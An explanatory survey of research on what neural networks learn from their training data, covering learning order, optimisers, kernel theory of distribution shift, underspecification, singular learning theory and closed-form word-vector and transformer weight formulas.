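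Networks pretrained on ImageNet learned these statistics in the same order, so random starting weights don't explain it. Refinetti and colleagues also derived the order mathematically for a single artificial neuron. The neuron first uses the difference between the class means, then the covariances, and then fourth-order statistics. Its boundary between the classes stays linear throughout training, so it uses more of the data's statistics without computing a more complex kind of function.

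Two networks can be equally accurate while relying on different information. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, therefore reversed the design, training networks on real photographs and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they edited the images of one class to have the means and covariances of another, while changing the pixels as little as possible. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the other class. Random guessing would assign 10% to that class, and a network that ignored the edit would assign even fewer.

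Another test used images that had the means and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. These images are far from the training distribution, and people can't recognise anything in the CIFAR-10 versions. The networks' accuracy on them rose early in training, then fell, often to below chance, as the networks learned more about real photographs.

For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. Belrose and colleagues generated text that matched only the single-token or pair frequencies of the training data for Pythia, a family of language models. The models' loss on this text fell until between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. It then fell again in the larger models, apparently because they had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent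 Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that larger models move further towards the statistics of longer sequences. Models still give too much probability to words that are common overall.

In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) extended the result to networks that generate images by removing noise. For about the first 1,000 steps, their network removed noise equally well from real photographs and from random images with the same means and covariances. They also proved, for a simplified network, that the number of examples needed to learn pairwise statistics grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions d, while the number needed for fourth-order statistics grows at least as fast as d³. With 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, that means hundreds of examples for pairwise statistics and millions for fourth-order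 ones. But if the two share an underlying cause, learning the pairwise statistics helps the network learn the fourth-order ones, and the number of examples needed for both is proportional to d.

It is unclear whether networks learn simple patterns first because they are simple. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests that networks may just favour frequent patterns, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to be simple. This fits the linear theory, in which repeating an example strengthens the modes it contributes to. The distinction matters to developers because they can change how often a pattern occurs more easily than they can make it simpler.

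### The optimiser can change the order

The results for linear networks assume gradient descent. Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update so that all its modes have the same size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that a simplified version makes all modes grow at the same speed. The time to learn a mode of strength s is then proportional to √s. A mode with s = 4 takes twice as long as one with s = 1, so the network finishes learning the weaker mode first.

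The choice of optimiser can affect how a network generalises outside its training data. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to count in a circle of eight numbers, in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with gradient descent, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but it did poorly on these when trained with Muon. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned one structure common to all the steps with gradient descent, but learned the steps more separately with Muon.

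Muon sometimes does better than gradient descent. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra pixel whose position gave away the answer, then removed the pixel to see how well each network had learned the digits. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the stronger pattern. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to become the stronger pattern.

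These experiments are small, and nobody yet knows how to train very large models with plain gradient descent. Belrose and colleagues found the usual order with AdamW, another common optimiser, so the order isn't specific to plain gradient descent. Still, anyone who uses a network's training data to predict what it has learned should also ask how its developers trained it.

### A theory of test error under shift

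Kernel regression lets us calculate how the order of learning affects errors on shifted data. It predicts the label of a new input from the labels of training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain training conditions. The kernel and the training distribution together determine patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each with a strength η. These patterns correspond to the modes above.

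Suppose the true function contains an amount aᵢ of pattern φᵢ. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculate that, averaged over training sets of P examples, the model learns the share

Pηᵢ / (Pηᵢ + κ)

of it. The number κ depends on the kernel, the size of the training set and how strongly training penalises complicated functions. The part still missing is mᵢ = aᵢκ/(Pηᵢ + κ). If the labels contain no noise, the test error is

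Σ mᵢmⱼOᵢⱼ + a term for variation between training sets,

where the sum runs over all pairs of patterns and Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢφⱼ over the test distribution. If the test and training distributions are the same, Oᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. A shift changes these weights.

For example, suppose the true function contains two patterns in equal amounts, and the model has learned 90% of one and 50% of the other, so the missing parts are 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows the first term of the error for three test distributions, assuming the two patterns are uncorrelated in each.

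| Test distribution | Weight of the well-learned pattern | Weight of the half-learned pattern | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Favours the well-learned pattern | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Favours the half-learned pattern | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 |

A shift can therefore make a test easier. Canatar and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 handwritten eights and nines. They kept the training distribution fixed and used their formula to find one set of frequencies for the test images that should lower the error and another that should raise it. The error of a real network with 2,000 units in each hidden layer closely matched both predictions. The Ben-David bound could not have predicted the improvement, because it only adds to the training error.

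In a linear example with 120 input dimensions, the correct answer depended on 60 of them, but mostly on the first 40. Training on inputs that varied only in those 40 dimensions gave better results when examples were scarce. But because the other 20 didn't vary in the training data, the model could never learn how the answer depended on them. Some error therefore remained however many examples it received.

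The theory also explains how more training data can worsen results after a shift. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, gave a kernel model prompts with several points that followed a hidden linear rule and one point whose value it had to predict. The training prompts used only 16 rules, while the test prompts used new ones. The model first learned the average of the 16 rules. It then learned to roughly work out the rule from the points in the prompt, and finally began to match each prompt to the most similar of the 16. Its error on new rules was lowest at the middle stage and then rose, while its error on the 16 kept falling.

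Experiments with up to 50,000 prompts agreed with the theory, and the curves beyond that number are predictions. Turnbull and Simon report that transformers start memorising much later when the training rules have weaker higher-order statistics, even if the number of rules is the same. This suggests that the result isn't limited to kernels.

### Checking what a test relies on

The theory suggests checking any claim of generalisation by asking which patterns the test relies on and whether training was long and rich enough for the network to learn them. Suppose most dogs in the shelter photos are on grass and most cats are on sofas. Average colour then separates many of the photos, and a network will probably learn it early. Night-time photos contain little colour, so the classifier has to rely on shape, and its accuracy on daytime photos doesn't show how well it has learned to do that.

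Two methods from Belrose and colleagues can test this. If the classifier correctly labels images that have only the average colours of cat or dog photos, it can do so without using shape. If it labels a dog photo as a cat after the photo is recoloured to match a typical cat photo, the classifier relies too much on colour. Running both tests at several points in training would show whether this reliance is fading.

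If the pattern is weak but present in the data, more training or more examples of it should help. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes using a proxy model's losses to identify difficult examples, then repeating or rephrasing them in the main training data. If the network does worse on the test late in training than it did before, an earlier checkpoint may be better.

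A pattern can also be useful but redundant. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests in which a simple and a complex feature each predict the label perfectly. In one test, every image combines either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their answers. In the linear theory, each mode contributes its own share of the error until the network learns it. But in this test, learning the digit removes nearly all the error, which leaves almost none to drive learning about the vehicle.

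Larger networks and several standard remedies didn't help, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to make networks use the vehicle too. More varied training data would also help, as in the XOR example.

### Patterns the theory can't time

Kernel theory assumes that the measure of similarity between inputs stays fixed during training. Most practical networks change their internal features as they train, so a pattern that was weak under the original features may become strong under the new ones. The formula for test error also requires knowing the test distribution, and its derivation uses a method from physics that isn't fully rigorous. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives formulas for error under covariate shift at each point in training, but only for models whose features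 are random and fixed.

Some patterns also have no simpler part for a network to learn first. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of three particular switches are on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the others. Knowing the state of any one or two switches gives no information about the label. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes an earlier finding that networks learn such rules in a sudden jump, after a long period of gradual progress that isn't visible in the loss.

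The linear theory also has plateaus and jumps, but in it the strength of a mode predicts when its jump will come. The pairwise statistics give no such prediction for the switches. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), language models also learn facts after a long plateau, whose length depends on how often the people or things involved appear in the data. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network has finished learning.

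## Telling apart solutions that fit the training data equally well

Two networks can learn different rules and get the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. These models may give very different answers when the distribution shifts, and a test on data from the original distribution doesn't show which of them a developer has.

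One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine this difference but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first and under 5% in the second.

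Underspecification, in which copies of a model trained in the same way differ from one another, is distinct from a case where the wrong rule best predicts the training labels. One skin-cancer classifier was trained on photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious moles. Because the marks carried real information about the diagnosis, the best possible predictor for those photographs would use them, and every well-trained copy would have the same fault.

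### Training the same model many times

In the classic demonstration, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer changed between runs. On new examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

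The researchers then used HANS, a test designed to catch shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the first sentence was passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") and the second reversed the roles, no copy scored above 4%, so retraining would not have helped.

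Small technical choices can also shift the average. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), BERT-base scored about 84% on MNLI with either of two training programs, but 54% on HANS with one and 69% with the other.

D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests, which check a model on inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness, to look for the same problem. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on far more images. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

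| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. Copies with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for about half of the ObjectNet images, compared with a quarter of the ImageNet images from the same classes.

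The problem also affected medical models. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The smaller number of images from that camera probably doesn't explain this. All these models are old, and few can afford to train a large current model many times to repeat the experiment.

### Two rules for brackets

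In the studies above, nobody knew exactly which rules the copies had learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, designed a task with two known candidate rules. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads a string of brackets and answers true or false. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

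| String | Equal counts | Properly nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | Yes | Yes | Training, labelled true |
|))() | No | No | Training, labelled false |
| ))(( | Yes | No | Only in the out-of-distribution test |

Both rules are right on every training example. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with different depths, settings and random starting points, each on up to a million strings. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds they were trained on. On strings like the last one in the table, most of the transformers either accepted nearly all of the strings or rejected most of them.

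A small third group accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. This rule misclassifies half of the false training examples, so these models must have used something else on familiar strings. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All the models in this group had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights.

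None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule, and two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer models. Weight decay made the nesting rule more common in two-layer models but the equal-count rule more common in three-layer models. It is therefore hard to say which rule is simpler without specifying the network.

### Why a lower test loss doesn't settle the question

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that many solutions can remain even when the test loss is as low as possible. They trained language models on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in the training distribution. A model could still obey the first rule by adding "bb", but whatever it writes after this prompt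 has no effect on the loss.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two versions that added training on impossible prompts.

| Training | Loss on familiar strings | Impossible prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra examples with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra examples with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses differ by about as much as they vary between runs. The experiment shows that all three kinds of model can exist at nearly the same loss, but ordinary training might not produce the two extremes, since both needed extra data.

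The argument also holds when the prompts are possible but very rare. Reizinger and colleagues consider a model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt. They construct a second model that differs only on long prompts of this kind, where it makes the second-best answer slightly more probable than the best. If such prompts make up a millionth of the distribution, the change adds less than about a millionth to the loss on a whole sequence. The second model has lost the ability to learn the task from examples, but a test of average loss would barely detect the difference.

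The choice between solutions must then depend on something other than the loss, such as the network's design, its starting weights or the training method. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers one account of this choice. It replaces the single network that training produces with a probability distribution over all possible weights.

### The posterior and the local learning coefficient

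This distribution is the posterior. It begins with a prior φ(w), which gives a probability density to each setting of the weights w before any data arrive. After n examples, the density becomes proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−nL(w)),

where L(w) is the average loss on those examples. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the exponential is the probability that the network gives to all n labels together. Weights that predict the data well therefore gain probability.

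A solution occupies a region of weights, and its posterior probability depends on the size of the region as well as on its lowest loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a slowly changing factor,

V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a good enough setting of the weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate this with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², λ is 1 and halving ε halves the area. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4 and the area shrinks by only 16%, because either weight can change freely while the other is zero. A low λ means many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and in this sense the solution is simple.

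In classical models with one best setting of the weights, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be far lower, since many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. λ also depends on the data distribution, because the same change to the weights may increase the error on some inputs but not on others.

These quantities determine how probable each solution is. The factor exp(−nL) makes weights negligible once their loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The region's total probability is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is

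nL + λ log n,

plus smaller terms and a constant that is the same for every solution. L is now the solution's lowest loss, and the solution with the smaller sum is more probable.

Estimating λ doesn't require measuring a volume in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights w* and repeatedly take a small step that lowers the loss, add random noise, and pull the weights back towards w*. They record the loss along the way and calculate

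estimated λ = (n / log n) · (average loss during sampling − loss at w*).

With 100,000 examples, an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 87. A smaller rise means a simpler solution. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries over part of each previous step) led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. Most of the training losses had fallen to almost zero, so comparing them could not have revealed this difference.

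### When the simpler solution is more probable

Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.001 higher than an accurate solution's, and its λ is 20 lower. The simple solution is more probable as long as 0.001n is less than 20 log n.

| Examples (n) | Cost of the higher loss: 0.001n | Advantage of the lower λ: 20 log n | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 138 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 100 | 230 | Simple |
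| 250,000 | 250 | 249 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 276 | Accurate |

The simple solution is favoured up to about 250,000 examples. Beyond that, the more complex one is favoured, because the penalty for higher loss grows in proportion to n and the advantage of simplicity grows only with log n. If the simple solution fails only on rare inputs, its extra average loss is smaller and the switch comes later, at about 400 million examples for a difference of 0.000001. If the two losses are equal, as for the bracket rules, more data of the same kind never reverses the preference for the simple solution.

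Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that AI alignment, getting AI systems to do what people intend, could fail even if every training example is correct and only the intended behaviour reaches the lowest possible loss. A finite amount of data may still favour a simpler, unintended behaviour that handles most cases correctly but fails on some. They expect such shortcuts to be available because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. They add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone or robot could make these shortcuts more likely, since compression usually trades some accuracy for lower complexity.

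The mathematics supports this as a possibility. How likely it is depends on the losses and LLCs of real intended and unintended behaviours, and the argument includes no measurements of these. The simpler solution can also be the one developers want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite as evidence an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers had to infer a linear rule from examples in a prompt. During training, the transformers first approached a general method with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a solution that relied on memorised rules and had a higher estimated LLC.

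### Whether real training follows the posterior

The main objection is that developers don't draw networks from a posterior. Training starts at one point, follows the slope of the loss and stops after a limited time, so it may never reach the most probable region. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept this, but rely on the hypothesis that networks change during training somewhat as the posterior changes with more data. The order that Carroll and colleagues observed is consistent with this hypothesis.

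*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) gives a theoretical reply, treating the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material in which the low-loss weights are the pores. It derives that, in the long run, the weights within a region follow a posterior adjusted for how easily training can reach each part. The paper's experiments with several models and datasets agreed with this result. But the derivation assumes large batches, long training and an LLC that is nearly constant in the region. It also describes the weights around one solution better than the choice between two distant solutions, which is what matters for the brackets.

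The bracket results suggest that training matches the posterior only loosely. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) trained 100 new models on the original task. Most learned to compare counts, but some learned nesting. With equal losses and a million examples, lowering the LLC, λ, by 1 makes a solution about a million times as probable under the posterior, ignoring smaller terms. The posterior would therefore produce such a mixture only if the two solutions had almost equal LLCs. It seems more likely that the starting weights and the order of the data strongly influence the outcome.

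The theory could still predict which solution training prefers without predicting the proportions. Wang and Murfet describe the link between training and the posterior as a hypothesis. They support it by changing the data to select a bracket solution, as a later section explains.

Another objection is that the estimate of λ depends on how strongly the sampler pulls the weights back and how much noise it adds. If the pull is too strong, the sampler explores almost nothing, and if it is too weak, the sampler may move to another solution. The formula also assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss, which is often only roughly true of a trained network. In response, Lau and colleagues tested the method on linear networks of up to 100 million weights, where theory gives the correct λ, and their estimates were accurate. This is good evidence that the method works at that scale, though networks with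 non-linear layers could be harder. When comparing two solutions, the ranking matters more than the exact values, so a researcher can check whether changing the settings changes the ranking.

The theory may also add little to what researchers already knew, which is that networks tend to learn simple functions. Measuring a solution's complexity by the bits needed to specify its weights goes back at least to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. A defender can answer that "simple" is too vague to yield a prediction. The LLC gives a number for a particular solution, network and data distribution, and the formula gives the extra loss that a given amount of simplicity can offset. This precision is an advantage only if the numbers predict what training does.

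### Predicting failure from familiar inputs

A developer with one trained network may care more about which rule it learned than why. Li and colleagues looked for signs of the learned rule in their bracket models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much it draws on each position in a string. Some heads gave consistently different amounts of attention to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones so far than to other positions. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. The attention pattern helped predict which rule a model would apply, beyond what its depth and training settings could show.

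These heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers forced the models to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of head became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, while models with another type became better at it. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. Removing a component and testing on familiar data can therefore mislead us about what it does after a shift. Li and colleagues also had hundreds of small models and a known set of candidate rules, and a developer of a large model usually has neither.

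A more general approach measures the shape of a network's internal representations. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues tested this approach on networks trained on CIFAR-10 in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (ICLR 2026). A network turns each image into a list of numbers, so the images of one class form a cloud of points. The researchers estimated the cloud's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions of spread that matter for separating classes. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to classify CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

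Networks whose representations had a higher effective dimension on CIFAR-10 did better on CIFAR-100. Across five architectures, the correlation between effective dimension and CIFAR-100 performance was 0.68 to 0.95, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for CIFAR-10 accuracy. A plausible reason is that a network can learn to tell cats from dogs by discarding most of the differences among cats, and a new task may depend on some of those differences. This doesn't contradict the finding that a lower LLC went with better test accuracy, because that accuracy was measured on the training distribution and the LLC describes weights rather than representations.

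Chou and colleagues next took 20 published architectures, each with an older set of weights and a newer set that was more accurate on ImageNet. They tried to predict which set would do better on each of nine other image collections. Choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37.22% of the time, so the newer weights usually did worse. Predictions from the geometric measures were right 73.02% of the time.

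These results are useful for choosing a pretrained network to adapt to a new task. They are less direct evidence about a classifier whose task stays the same when the inputs change, because the new final layer was trained on labelled examples of the new data. The CIFAR-10 networks differed in learning rate and weight decay as well as random starting point, so the correlations don't show that geometry could identify the best of 100 networks trained with identical settings.

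## Finding the statistics of the training data in the weights

Attention patterns and the geometry of representations give clues about which rule a network has learned. In a few cases, researchers can also use a formula to calculate from the training data what a weight matrix should contain. The same formula shows how the matrix responds to inputs that never occurred in training.

### A matrix as a store of associations

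Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, called its vector or embedding, and a weight matrix turns one vector into another. Suppose we want a matrix that turns "cat" into "meows", "dog" into "barks" and "duck" into "quacks". The outer product of an output vector v and an input vector u is a table, written vuᵀ, in which each entry is one number from v times one number from u. Multiplying this table by a new input x gives v scaled by the similarity u·x. We can add three such tables:

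W = α₁v₁u₁ᵀ + α₂v₂u₂ᵀ + α₃v₃u₃ᵀ.

For any input, W produces a mixture of the three outputs. Each output's share depends on its strength α and on how similar the input is to the one stored with that output.

Retrieval is perfect if the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Three vectors of two numbers each can't all be at right angles, so they interfere. The table shows the resulting mixtures when every strength is 1.

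| Input | "meows" | "barks" | "quacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| dog (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| duck (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| kitten (0.96, −0.28), not stored | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.28 |

The largest score in each row is still the right one. But if the cat pair had a strength of 2, perhaps because the training text mentions cats more often, "dog" would score 1.6 for "meows" and 1 for "barks".

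Interference shrinks as vectors gain dimensions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) notes that theoretical studies of transformers commonly assume that embeddings are random and nearly at right angles. Trained embeddings aren't random, which can help. In the last row of the table, "kitten" gets the right answer although nobody stored it, because its vector is close to that of "cat". The overlap that causes errors between stored pairs also lets the matrix generalise, since an input at right angles to every stored input gets no response.

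Gradient descent produces matrices of this kind because each training example changes a weight matrix by an outer product of the matrix's input and the error at its output. The trained matrix is therefore its starting value plus a long sum of outer products. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) develops this view and points out a limit. The matrices in a transformer often receive a sum of several embeddings, and because a matrix is linear, it responds to "hot" plus "dog" with the sum of its responses to each word. Storing anything specific to "hot dog" requires a non-linear layer.

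*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) applies the same view to facts. It cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which the number of synthetic facts a language model could memorise grew almost in proportion to its number of weights. This view doesn't specify which pairs a network stores or how strongly, but for simple models of language we can calculate both from word counts.

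### Word vectors from word counts

The algorithm word2vec, published in 2013, gives each word a vector and trains the vectors so that words that often occur near each other have a large inner product. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of it exactly. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and PᵢPⱼ what that probability would be if words were placed at random. The inner products in their model approach

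Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The entry in M for a pair of words is 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as that, and −2 if they never do. With only d numbers per word, the model can't match the whole table, so it learns the d strongest modes of M. It learns the strongest first, along the same S-shaped curves as a two-layer linear network. The solution determines the word vectors up to a rotation, which doesn't change their inner products.

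To get this result, Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler function that is accurate for small vectors, and reduced the influence of frequent words. To see how much these changes hurt performance, they used two billion tokens of Wikipedia and represented each of 10,000 words with 200 numbers. They then added and subtracted these vectors to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"

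| Source of the vectors | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Training with word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training with the simplified loss | 65.1% |
| Calculation from M, without training | 66.3% |
| Calculation from log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), with negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Calculation from log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) | 8.4% |

The logarithm in the last row was the standard candidate for what word2vec learns, and it would be correct if d had no limit. But it goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so a compressed version uses most of its capacity on rare pairs. M avoids this because it never falls below −2. The strongest modes correspond to common subjects on Wikipedia, such as biography, government and geography, but modes around the hundredth have no obvious meaning.

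A word missing from the training text has no counts, so the formula gives it no vector. For words that do appear, the counts can determine how the vectors are arranged. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied the names of the months, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. They form a circle because how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so moving every month forward by one leaves the table of counts nearly unchanged. The modes of such a table are waves around the year. The two strongest are a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year, which together place the months around a circle.

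The researchers then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics and recalculated 1,000-number vectors for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the statistics they had removed. They left out May because the word has other meanings. Other words had supplied the missing information, since "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

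Here, a model has to compress the table to generalise to word pairs that never occurred. A model with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the gap in it, whereas a smaller model keeps only the strong modes, to which many words contribute. One can predict this generalisation from the data. It depends on each word being familiar and on the rest of the vocabulary following the same pattern.

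Karkada and colleagues found similar circles inside large language models, and matching curves for historical years, which don't repeat as months do. Their proofs cover only word vectors, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. In a large language model, the representation of "May" depends on the context, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

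### Transformer weights early in training

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the weights of a transformer near the start of training. They assume that all weights begin at or near zero, so the model first gives every word the same probability. The first training step then changes only the output matrix, which turns the model's internal numbers into predictions. The change is the learning rate times

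Bᵢⱼ = P(i) · P(j | i) − P(i)/V,

where P(j | i) is how often word j directly follows word i, and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. This is again a sum of outer products, with the model's uniform guess subtracted from what actually came next.

The other matrices don't change until the output matrix is no longer zero. From the second step, the value matrices, which determine what attention passes on from each word, combine B with a context table, Φ. Φ records how often one word appears anywhere before another in the text. In a collection of simple children's stories, it links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

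The matrices that control where the model attends change last. Their formula also includes BᵀB, a table of how interchangeable words are. Its values are high for pairs of frequent words that follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".

Together these tables let the model predict some word combinations it has never seen. Suppose "pond" and "frog" never occur in the same story, but "pond" often comes before "fish", and "frog" and "fish" otherwise follow the same words. The context table links "pond" to "fish", and the interchangeability table links "fish" to "frog", so the model gives "frog" a higher probability after "pond".

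Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer transformer with attention but no feed-forward layers, using a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the calculated and trained weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

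These matches are close, but the network had not learned much. Its loss in the second test fell from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210. A matrix can also match closely before it has much effect on the loss. Removing the calculated part from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, worse than uniform guessing, but removing it from any one attention matrix raised the loss by at most about 0.01.

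For the language model Pythia-1.4B, the researchers made a less direct comparison, checking which tokens the model represents as similar against what the formulas predict. Agreement was very strong early in training in nearly all layers, then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. The word statistics therefore describe a larger model well early in training, but they can't explain abilities it acquires later, such as checking whether brackets nest properly.

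### Which inputs a layer uses

The formulas for language depend on counting words. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a relation that applies to other kinds of data too, called the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer). For a layer with weights W, it holds that

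WᵀW is proportional to the average of ggᵀ over the training examples.

The gradient g measures how much the network's output changes for a small change in each of the layer's inputs. The diagonal of WᵀW contains the total squared weight on each input, and the diagonal of the average ggᵀ contains the average squared effect of each input on the output. So, roughly, a layer has large weights on the inputs that affect the output.

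Later versions raise the right-hand side, the squared gradient, to a power. A chain of L linear layers, each with the same single weight w, shows why. The output is w^L times the input, so the squared gradient with respect to the input is w^(2L). Raising it to the power 1/L gives w², which equals WᵀW. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the relation holds with this power for linear networks of any depth whose layers start out balanced.

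For non-linear networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Across 121 classification tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found median correlations above 0.85 between the two sides. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes the similarity as typically high but below 1, with the exact value depending on the starting weights, architecture, data and training method.

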